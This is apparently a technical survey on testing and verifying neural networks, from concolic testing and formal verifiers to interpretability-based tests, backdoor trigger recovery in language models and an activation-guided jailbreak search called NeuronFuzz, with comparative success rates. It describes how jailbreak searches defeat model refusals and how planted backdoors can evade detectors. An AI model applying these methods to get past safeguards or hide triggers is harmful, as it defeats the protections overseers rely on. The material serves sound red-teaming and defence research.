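*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* introduced DeepConcolic, which looks for inputs whose activation pattern differs from the seed's. It generates these inputs to increase coverage, then checks them for failures.

1. List the coverage requirements, for example that a certain unit must be on in at least one test, and cross off those that the existing tests meet.
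2. Run the tests to find the requirement that is closest to being met. For neuron coverage, this is the inactive unit with the highest value before its ReLU, after an adjustment for differences in scale between layers.
3. Write a linear program for the new pattern. With u for a unit's value before the ReLU and v for its value afterwards, the conditions are u = Σ w·v + b (the weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant), v = u ≥ 0 for a unit that must be on, and v = 0 > u for one that must be off. All units in earlier layers keep their states, the chosen unit changes, and the remaining units are free.
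4. Solve for the input that meets these conditions and is nearest to the existing test.
5. Keep the solution if it lies close enough to an image with a known label. Otherwise try again until the time allowed for this requirement runs out.
6. When the search ends, compare the network's label for each test with the label of the nearest known image. A difference counts as a failure.

In the worked example, DeepConcolic would start from (0.6, 0.2) and try to switch on unit 2. The nearest solution raises both inputs by 0.1, to (0.7, 0.3). Unit 2 now counts as on, so the two tests together reach 100% neuron coverage. But y is still 0.9, and the solver finds the failure only if the tester adds y < 0 to the conditions.

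If the linear program has no solution, the unit can't switch on while the earlier layers keep their current pattern. Another pattern may still allow it, so DeepConcolic proves that a unit is impossible to activate only if it is in the first hidden layer.

The experiments used one network for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The paper does not give the layer sizes. Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on the digits and 85.0% on the photographs when it limited the largest change to any pixel. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83% on the digits and 78% to 83% on the photographs. It finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours.

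Raising coverage did not expose many failures. With the same limit on changes, 13.9% of the tests for neuron coverage exposed a failure on the digits and 0.8% on the photographs. When DeepConcolic instead limited the number of changed pixels, the photographs had the higher rate, at 5.6% compared with 0.5% for the digits. Tests for sign-sign coverage, the more demanding criterion, exposed failures in 0.02% and 0.36% of cases. These figures are consistent with the weak correlations between coverage and failure in other studies of image networks.

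### Proving that no failure exists

DeepCheck and DeepConcolic examine only some of the patterns, so neither can show that a network has no failures. Complete verification can show this for a stated set of inputs. The verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and determines whether any allowed input violates the condition. "Complete" means the verifier always reaches an answer given enough time.

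Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It lets a solution violate the ReLU conditions temporarily and tries to repair the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the repairs keep failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Marabou is a later tool from the same line of work.

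The leading verifiers now combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound. Suppose a tester wants to prove that the example network never fails when x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.7. The true minimum of y over these inputs is 0.1, so the claim is correct.

The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Since h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.7, y ≥ 0 − 0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2. The result is inconclusive, because h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.7 may not occur on the same input.

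Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −1 to 0.7, and over this range the ReLU lies below a straight line, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.41(x₁ + x₂). For unit 1, h₁ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) holds for any slope α from 0 to 1. Together these give

y ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − 0.41(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5.

With α = 0 the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.2, and with α = 1 it is −0.49. The best choice, α = 0.41, gives −0.08, which is closer to the true value but still negative.

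Branching on unit 2 completes the proof. If unit 2 is off, y = h₁ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If unit 2 is on, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and taking α = 1 gives y ≥ 1.5 − 2x₂ ≥ 0.1. Both cases are safe, and the verifier never had to split unit 1. Each unit that needs no split halves the number of patterns to examine, so the savings in a larger network can be enormous.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, does this on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent, and the β part of the method brings the conditions from each split into the bounds. Units that are always on or always off across the allowed inputs need no split at all. One set of competition problems makes this visible. Its designers rewrote existing networks so that they computed the same function with more undecided units, which made the same properties harder to verify.

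A negative bound does not prove that a failure exists, so the verifier keeps splitting and usually also searches for a failing input directly. Once it has split every undecided ReLU, the network is linear within each case, so the lowest output it finds comes from an actual input, which the tester can run. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive timeout.

Counterexamples are also easier to trust than proofs. The competition's organisers ran every submitted counterexample on a reference copy of the network, but they could usually catch a false proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

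### What verifiers could handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
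| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 each | Limits on the advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of sentence vectors | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generator joined to a discriminator | 500,000 to 68 million | Generated car appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
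| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer, and were nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of the transformer problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to α,β-CROWN, because its developers designed the transformer problems and removed those that a simple method could already prove.

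Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and the transformer problem set would rarely expose a false proof, since it excluded nearly all cases with known counterexamples.

The safeNLP problems are the closest to language. One classifier detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes 30 numbers from it as input. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 problems, but each counterexample is a vector, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

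### Obstacles in language models

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Its MLP layers contain 36,864 units, and each unit computes a value for every token, so a 100-token prompt produces about 3.7 million values. If the units were ReLUs, there could be up to 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on/off patterns. GPT-2 uses smoother units instead. A verifier can put linear bounds around such a unit's curve and tighten them by splitting the unit's input range, but no finite number of splits makes the unit exactly linear.

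With attention, fixing the state of every unit no longer leaves a linear program. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can read. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for each position, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average. A change to the prompt can alter both the query and the keys, so the scores contain products of unknowns.

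Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that these products cause the difficulty. When the query and the keys can vary within boxes, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time. DART takes a similar shortcut with products of unknown inputs.

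Other researchers are tightening the approximations. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) improves the bounds on the products. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) derive the tightest possible bound on softmax given only the range of each score, and test it on small image models. The error in Ataei's bound shrinks roughly with the square of the change to the input. Across all the heads of GPT-2 small, this bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than standard linear bounds. But it covers only one head at a time, and the changes are made to the head's input vectors after normalisation.

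Normalisation is an obstacle because language models divide the vector at each position by a measure of how much its elements vary, which depends on the input. The competition's vision transformers instead use batch normalisation, whose scaling is fixed after training.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues take certification further into pretrained language models. They certify which token a head attends to most when the vectors representing the prompt's tokens change slightly. Part of their improvement comes from requiring the attention weights to sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is always the largest.

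They applied the method to two heads of GPT-2 small that earlier research had described as both detecting a repeated word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they could certify the first head's main target every time but the second head's only once. Single inputs had not revealed this difference. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, they certified 41% of cases, although a strong search for violations suggested that up to 91% were stable. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The results that span several layers rely on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin, so they are weaker than ordinary proofs.

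The larger limitation is that the changes are too small to reach another prompt. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed changes of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, which is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token substitution, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt. A small region around an image contains many slightly different images that a camera might record, but a red teamer can only type tokens.

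A solver could instead search over tokens directly. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Ataei shows that the exact worst case for a single head can still be computed efficiently when each position has a list of allowed tokens. This result requires the positions to vary independently, and after the first layer they don't, because each position's vector already contains information from other tokens. If a solver returns a vector rather than tokens, the tester still has to find a prompt that produces that vector.

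All of this applies to one pass through the network, but a response takes one pass per token. Each token the model selects is in effect a branch with tens of thousands of outcomes. If the model selects tokens at random, the property also has to be about the probability of a failure.

Even a much faster verifier would need a condition to check, and nobody has a formula for a harmful response. The image generator in the competition posed a similar problem. Its designers could not write a formula for "this picture shows a car 20 metres away", so they attached a second network that estimates the distance and verified the two as a single system. A red team could attach a judge to a language model in the same way, but a proof would then show only that the judge never flags a response, and a counterexample might be a harmless response that the judge flagged by mistake. The tester could also choose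 a simpler condition, such as a high probability that the response begins with a refusal, but a model can begin with an apology and then comply.

### Gradients, loose bounds and simplified descriptions

Gradient search needs neither a list of patterns nor a solver, but it can get stuck. In the worked example, a search starting at (0.6, 0.2) reduces y by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ until it reaches (0.4, 0.4), where both units are off, y is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. It never reaches the line where unit 2 would switch on because it moves parallel to that line. Restarting elsewhere solves the problem here, since every start with x₁ + x₂ > 1 leads to a failure, and those starts make up half the square.

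The competition gives an idea of how much a solver adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches along gradients and then tries linear bounds without branching. On eight groups of problems it found the same number of counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, including all 662 for the sentence classifiers. The most important exception is SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where gradient search was unlikely to find them. SuperSimple found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The gap in proofs was larger, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Red teamers want failures rather than proofs, so these results support trying gradient search first, at least for inputs that can vary continuously.

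Loose bounds can also guide a search. If x₂ may go up to 1 in the example, the best linear bound is y ≥ 0.5 − x₂. This bound is lowest at x₂ = 1, and running the network there produces a failure whenever x₁ is above 0.5. As with SAGE's inexact predictions, running the network corrects any error in the calculation. In a deep language model, however, the bounds may become too loose to distinguish promising inputs from the rest.

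Another approach is to reason about a simpler description of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact-proofs method, in which researchers write a verifier program V(θ, E) that takes the model's weights θ and an explanation E of its mechanism, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is poor, but the guaranteed accuracy is then low or the proof is long.

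*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this to one-layer transformers without MLPs that output the largest of K numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Proving the model's accuracy by running every input takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. If researchers have found that the attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, they can instead check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs receives sufficiently more attention, and that each of the 64 numbers is copied correctly. The study found preliminary evidence that better understanding of a model leads to shorter proofs, although the part about copying remained hard to shorten.

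The main obstacle was that small, unstructured errors accumulated. An explanation leaves out many minor effects of the weights, and a proof must allow for all of them acting in the worst direction at once. If there are 100 effects of at most 0.1 each, the proof must allow for a total error of 10, though with random signs the total would typically be about 1. The researchers suggest accepting guarantees for typical cases instead, but this would give up certainty about the unusual inputs that red teamers look for.

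These models are far smaller than any chatbot, and the method bounds average accuracy instead of searching for failures. Still, an incomplete proof can help a tester. If the check on attention fails for a pair of numbers, the tester knows to run the sequences that contain that pair.

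## Building test cases from an understood mechanism

Someone who knows how part of a network works can design a test from that knowledge, as programmers often do with code. If a function compares dates as text, the obvious test is 2 October against 10 October, because "10" sorts before "2". With a network, the tester finds out what a component responds to, works out which input would make it respond wrongly, and runs the network on that input. This method needs no coverage score or solver, but the description of the component has to be right.

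### Copy-and-paste tests on image classifiers

Researchers first built test cases from an understood mechanism in image models between 2019 and 2023. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues published activation atlases, which average a classifier's activations over many images and draw a synthetic picture for each average. The part of the atlas that favoured "wok" over "frying pan" contained shapes like noodles, so they pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, and the classifier called the pan a wok. Tests that paste part of one natural image into another to change the classifier's answer became known as copy-and-paste tests.

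Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for a logical formula to describe each unit, such as "(water or river) and not blue". They scored a formula C for unit n by how far the two overlap:

IoU(n, C) = (places where n is active and C is true) / (places where n is active or C is true)

A perfect description scores 1. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, single concepts averaged 0.059 and formulas of up to ten concepts averaged 0.099. If a unit is active at 100 places and its formula is true at 100 places, a score of 0.099 means they overlap at only 18. The longer formulas were clearly better but still missed most of what the units did. In a sample of 128 units, 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

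Mu and Andreas also studied a small text model that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The formula that best described when one unit was active was roughly that the second sentence contains "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and its activity raised the score for contradiction. Adding "sleeping" to a compatible second sentence should therefore push the model towards a wrong answer. They built what they call crude tests of this kind for both models, inserting words or image patches to activate chosen units, and report that the predictions changed predictably.

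A side result from the same work may be more useful to a red team. The better a formula described a unit in the text model, the less accurate the model was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). The text model judges whether one sentence follows from another, which takes more than spotting single words, so a unit that a simple word rule describes well has probably learned a shortcut. A tester could start with those units.

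In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Some of its units responded to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. This suggested that CLIP might mistake a written word for the object it names. As predicted, when they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. However, a tester who knew only that CLIP had learned from captioned web images might well have tried a label too.

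### Automating the search

The early copy-and-paste tests on classifiers needed a person to interpret pictures or formulas, guess, and try again. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this search. They first optimised synthetic patches that made a classifier mistake one class for another. They then compared the patches' activations in the last hidden layer with those of 265,457 natural images and kept the 300 most similar images, leaving out any that the classifier itself placed near the target class. They pasted each of the 300 into 50 photographs and kept the ten that worked best.

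Pasting every natural image into all 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs for each pair of classes. Testing only the shortlist takes 15,000 runs, plus the compute needed to optimise the synthetic patches.

The method found working patches for all nine copy-and-paste cases that the researchers knew of from earlier work on ImageNet classifiers. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% fooled the classifier at least half the time. When the classes were unrelated, such as an item of clothing and a traffic object, only one patch in 1,000 did.

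As a control, the researchers used patches cut from photographs of the target class itself, and 10.4% of those worked at least half the time. This shows how strongly a real piece of the target sways the classifier, but not what the activations contributed to the search. Testing that would require drawing 300 natural images at random and screening them in the same way.

The method also reverses the original idea, since nobody has to understand the mechanism before the search starts. The search produces the patches, and a person then describes the pattern they show, for example that the model classifies envelopes with cats on them as cartons.

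### Planted flaws with known answers

Tools for finding unknown flaws are hard to judge because nobody has a list of the flaws to check against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting twelve flaws in an image classifier. Each flaw made the classifier give a particular wrong answer when an image contained a trigger, which was a small sticker, an overall visual style such as wood grain, or an ordinary object. For instance, the classifier tended to label a picture containing a fork as a cicada.

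Researchers tested nine methods of feature synthesis, which constructs an input that produces a chosen response in the network without needing examples of the trigger. Each of a thousand participants saw the pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people were right no more than 50% of the time overall, and no method helped them recognise the style triggers.

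Two of the nine methods came close to testing an understood component. For these, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the last hidden layer in turn, chose the ten units that most increased the score for the planted answer, and generated images of what those units responded to. These images helped people less than images made for the output unit of the planted class. The researchers suggest that several units together recognise a trigger, and that each unit also responds to many unrelated things.

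All nine methods needed access to the network's internals, so the study doesn't compare them with methods that work without that access. Planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than flaws that arise naturally, so the low scores are more discouraging.

### Text that activates a chosen feature

In a language model, a tester can pick a sparse autoencoder feature with a known description and look for text that activates it. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried this on 205 features from two small models. They started with a search that uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the activation, with a penalty for unnatural text. Because a search that changes one token at a time often gets stuck, they added two variants in which another language model periodically rewrites or fills in parts of the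 candidate texts.

This study does include a search that didn't use the model's internals. The researchers gave GPT-4o each feature's description and its strongest known examples, and asked it to write text that would activate the feature. The gradient searches produced a higher activation than GPT-4o on 97% to 99% of the features, and a higher activation than the strongest examples from a large body of text on about 95% to 97%. The comparison with GPT-4o gave the gradient searches an advantage, because the goal was to raise an internal quantity that GPT-4o could not measure. GPT-4o did best on another task, which was to change the word the model predicted next in a short story, though it was told the word and the gradient searches were not given it in words.

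Relying on a feature's description can also lead a tester to build the wrong test. One description misled GPT-4o, while the gradient search showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1".

Better descriptions may be coming. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents experiment on individual units of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe what they do. Text written from these descriptions alone could activate units more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. A judge model given a unit's description could also distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Near misses would be a harder test than random text, but the result is much better than the formulas from 2020.

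The descriptions in these studies predict high activation, not failure, so the tester still has to know which unit or feature leads to bad behaviour.

### From circuits to failures

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. Tracing one can show how a component contributes to an error. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences in which one name appears twice and another once, and the model should continue with the name that appears once. Some attention heads in the circuit detect the repeated name and others suppress it, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When the researchers tried this, the model preferred the wrong name in about 23% of cases, up from under 1%. Adding a third mention of the name that already appeared twice did not have this effect,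 so the extra text alone was not the cause. The whole method worked here, but on a very simple task and an old model.

Several circuit studies from 2026 work in the opposite direction, from a known failure to its explanation. They use Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French.

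*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) locates where the trigger takes effect by copying activations from one run into another. The model forms its representation of the trigger in the first quarter of its layers, and the trigger uses components that normally handle the output language. A detector that looks for strange, isolated components could therefore miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) adds that language probes still classify the text as English well into the later layers, so a detector that looks for early signs of French would also fail.

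*LLM Forensics* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features in the attention and MLP layers could detect the trigger, but changing them did little to the behaviour. Features of the running vector at a bottleneck between layers gave much more control. A test aimed at a component would prove nothing if that component is active whenever the failure occurs but doesn't cause it.

All three studies began with a known trigger. That let the researchers check their explanations, but a red team usually has to find the trigger.

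### Reconstructing hidden triggers

Graham and colleagues included this harder problem in their benchmark. They gave two gradient search methods a backdoored model and the bad behaviour, and measured how often each recovered the trigger. The better method recovered one-token triggers in 5.1% of cases, and neither ever recovered a trigger of two or three tokens. The model's behaviour doesn't change until the whole trigger is present, just as a program doesn't take the branch at "if (x + 7 == 13)" until a fuzzer supplies the exact value of x.

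They had much more success with one model when they trained a probe on examples of its trigger and searched for text that activated the probe. The resulting prompts produced the behaviour nearly 100% of the time. But this method requires examples of the trigger, and a tester who has those has already solved most of the problem.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the blind search by obtaining a shortlist first. Their scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Given an almost empty prompt, such a model often reproduces these examples, trigger included. The scanner collects many such outputs, extracts the fragments that recur, and places each fragment in front of ordinary questions. It then computes a score in which lower means more suspicious:

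score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal response

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. "Attention" is how much the model's attention heads attend to the fragment while processing the question. It is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last part falls when the model's normal response becomes unlikely. The scanner runs the ten best fragments on the model and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the responses enough.

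The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model output a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of these five, the reconstructed trigger did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, so it is as useful a finding for a red team as the real trigger.

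The researchers compared the scanner with two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT uses the probabilities a model assigns to output tokens, while ICLScan uses only the model's responses.

| Backdoored model | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
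| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers told it what the planted behaviour was. The gap to BAIT is smaller. BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models, but the paper lists 6 and 12, so differences of a few points mean little.

It is hard to tell how much of the scanner's success comes from the model's internals. The shortlist comes from text that the model writes, and two of the three parts of the score come from output probabilities. Only the attention part uses the network's internals. Running the scanner without the attention part would show how much they contribute.

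Many of these backdoors responded to fragments of their triggers, which gives the scanner an advantage that a program fuzzer rarely has, since a password check in software normally accepts only the exact password. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In principle, a search could use these partial responses to work toward the full trigger, though Bullwinkel and colleagues found that responses to fragments varied a lot between models. They also note that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

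Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Triggers that depend on meaning are a particular problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with such a trigger would reveal it in the same way, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger.

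That study uses differences in activations to find prompts close to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases about deployment first. For another, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing archaic characters. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, but they narrow the search to a topic that a person or a fuzzer could then explore.

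### Too few mechanisms understood

The successful predictions above concern simple tasks or deliberately planted flaws. A red team has no comparable explanation of the mechanism that might lead a current chatbot to help with a prohibited request. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the hoped-for benefits.

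Two of the largest interpretability teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to explain how a model's parts produce its behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now gives priority to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months.

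In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He blames earlier confusion largely on weak tools and design flaws in one old image model. He calls this a working hypothesis. Some of the evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues at the same company, Goodfire, who found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised a language model's loss by only 2.9%. A tester might then need to consider only the strong activations for a given prompt. But rare failures could depend on weak activations that barely affect average loss. Even with well-described neurons, a tester would still need to work out how they combine to produce a refusal.

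Tools that translate activations into text require less understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys several, including the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a layer's activations tend to make the model output later. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary work on an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate concepts a model reasons with. Lindsey says that such translation is proving feasible and that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on it, but that it is not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

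A red team can tolerate more errors in translated activations than a monitor can, because it runs every test on the model anyway. Suppose a model answers a request it should have refused, and the translated activations mention fiction. The tester can write prompts that make the same request with and without a fictional setting, then count the refusals in each group.

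## Guiding prompt search with a score read from activations

Testers can use activations to guide a search even when nobody can explain the mechanism behind a refusal. They train a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely a prompt is to contain a harmful request, and the search favours prompts that lower this score. The score is available before the model generates a response.

### Grading failed attempts

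A well-defended model refuses almost every prompt that an ordinary search produces. *NeuronFuzz* combined each of 4,000 harmful requests with one of 20 jailbreak prompts and tested the combined prompts on five open-weight models. The attempts succeeded 39% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 22% on Llama-3.1-8B and 14% on DeepSeek-R1-14B, but only 1.2% on Gemma-4-E4B and 0.35% on GPT-OSS-20B, or about one success in 286 attempts.

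A pass/fail result carries one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely. At a success rate of 0.35%, it carries about 0.03 bits on average, although the tester still has to generate and judge a whole response to get it. Pass/fail feedback also doesn't distinguish a refused prompt that nearly worked from one that had no chance, so the fuzzer has no reason to mutate the first rather than the second. A program fuzzer has the same problem with the branch "if (x + 7 == 13)" when it sees only whether the condition was true.

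An internal score can make the search more like guessing a password that the program checks one byte at a time. If the model refuses three prompts with scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.71, the fuzzer can concentrate on the third. Scoring a prompt takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the network.

NeuronFuzz credits coverage-guided fuzzing as its inspiration, but its method works more like directed fuzzing, where the tester picks a place in the program, such as a recently changed line, and the fuzzer prefers inputs whose runs come closer to it. Coverage-guided fuzzing rewards an input for differing from earlier ones. A search guided by an internal score instead rewards a prompt for lowering that score, so a near-copy of an earlier prompt is worth keeping if its score is slightly lower, and new activations alone earn nothing.

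Guiding the search with a score read from activations avoids the main weakness of coverage, which is that new activations don't necessarily mean failure. But the search will tend to miss failures unrelated to what the score measures. The distance to the target is also less reliable than in directed fuzzing, because a directed fuzzer can compute it from the program's structure, while a tester of neural networks has to estimate it from examples.

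Some graded signals don't require activations. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a model to compare each attempt with the best one so far, which produces a usable score even when both fail. *AgenticRed* (2026) gives its search the log probability of the judge's verdict as well as the verdict. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the tested model describes what stopped an attempt, and that description informs the next one. Many older attacks use the probability that the model will begin its response with agreement, such as "Sure". An internal score should therefore beat these signals, as well as plain pass/fail feedback, to show that using internals is worth the extra effort.

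### How NeuronFuzz computes and uses its score

The researchers recorded the activations of units in the model's MLP layers on harmful and harmless requests. Some of these were pairs, with the same jailbreak text around a harmful request and a harmless one. The pairs make it harder for a classifier to rely on odd wording, which is a likely confound in the studies of jailbreaks and coverage. The researchers then repeatedly fitted a classifier to random subsets of the data and kept the units that it consistently used as signs of harm.

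A logistic regression combines the selected units into one number:

score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a(x) + b))

Here a(x) is the vector of the selected units' rescaled activations on prompt x, w contains a weight for each unit, and b is a constant. The score is close to 1 for prompts whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples and close to 0 for the rest.

The search keeps the request fixed and changes only the text around it. Gradients of the score show which positions in that text affect it most, and a small language model generates words that would fit there. Because a token can't change slightly, the gradient is used only to locate the position. The search is more likely to mutate versions with lower scores further.

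The tested model generates a response only at the end of the search. Two judge models classify it, and people decide when the judges disagree. A bad score can therefore waste the search, but it cannot turn a refusal into a reported success.

On the 4,000 test prompts, successful jailbreaks had lower average scores than failed ones on every model (0.49 to 0.63, compared with 0.91 to 0.97). For three of the models, the researchers also sorted the prompts by score into ten groups and calculated each group's success rate. The rank correlation between score and success rate was −0.93 for DeepSeek-R1-14B, −0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.98 for Gemma-3-4B, where −1 would mean that the success rate fell at every step up in score.

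These correlations probably overstate how well the score ranks candidates during a search. Averaging over groups of about 400 prompts hides most of the noise in individual scores. Much of the pattern could come from differences between the 20 jailbreak prompts, whereas a search mostly compares small variations on one prompt. The researchers also picked this type of classifier from five because it had the strongest correlations, then reported the same correlations as evidence that the score works. Of the other four types, one averaged −0.89 and the rest about −0.6.

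This analysis leaves out GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-E4B because they produced too few successes, about 14 and 48 out of 4,000. These are also the models on which a tester most needs graded feedback, and the evidence for them has to come from the search itself.

### Discovery rates on five models

The researchers compared NeuronFuzz with four existing attack methods, using the same 100 harmful requests:

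- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes an agreeing response more likely.
- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve whole prompts towards the same goal.
- PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt after each response.
- LLM-Fuzzer has a language model mutate prompts and uses judged responses as feedback.

PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer need only the model's responses. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a working prompt, followed by the average time per success in seconds. The second column shows how often at least one unmodified starting prompt worked.

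| Model | Starting prompts | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 19% / 587 | 47% / 470 | 94% / 43 | 93% / 115 | 100% / 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 91% / 622 | 86% / 557 | 81% / 51 | 97% / 98 | 100% / 51 |
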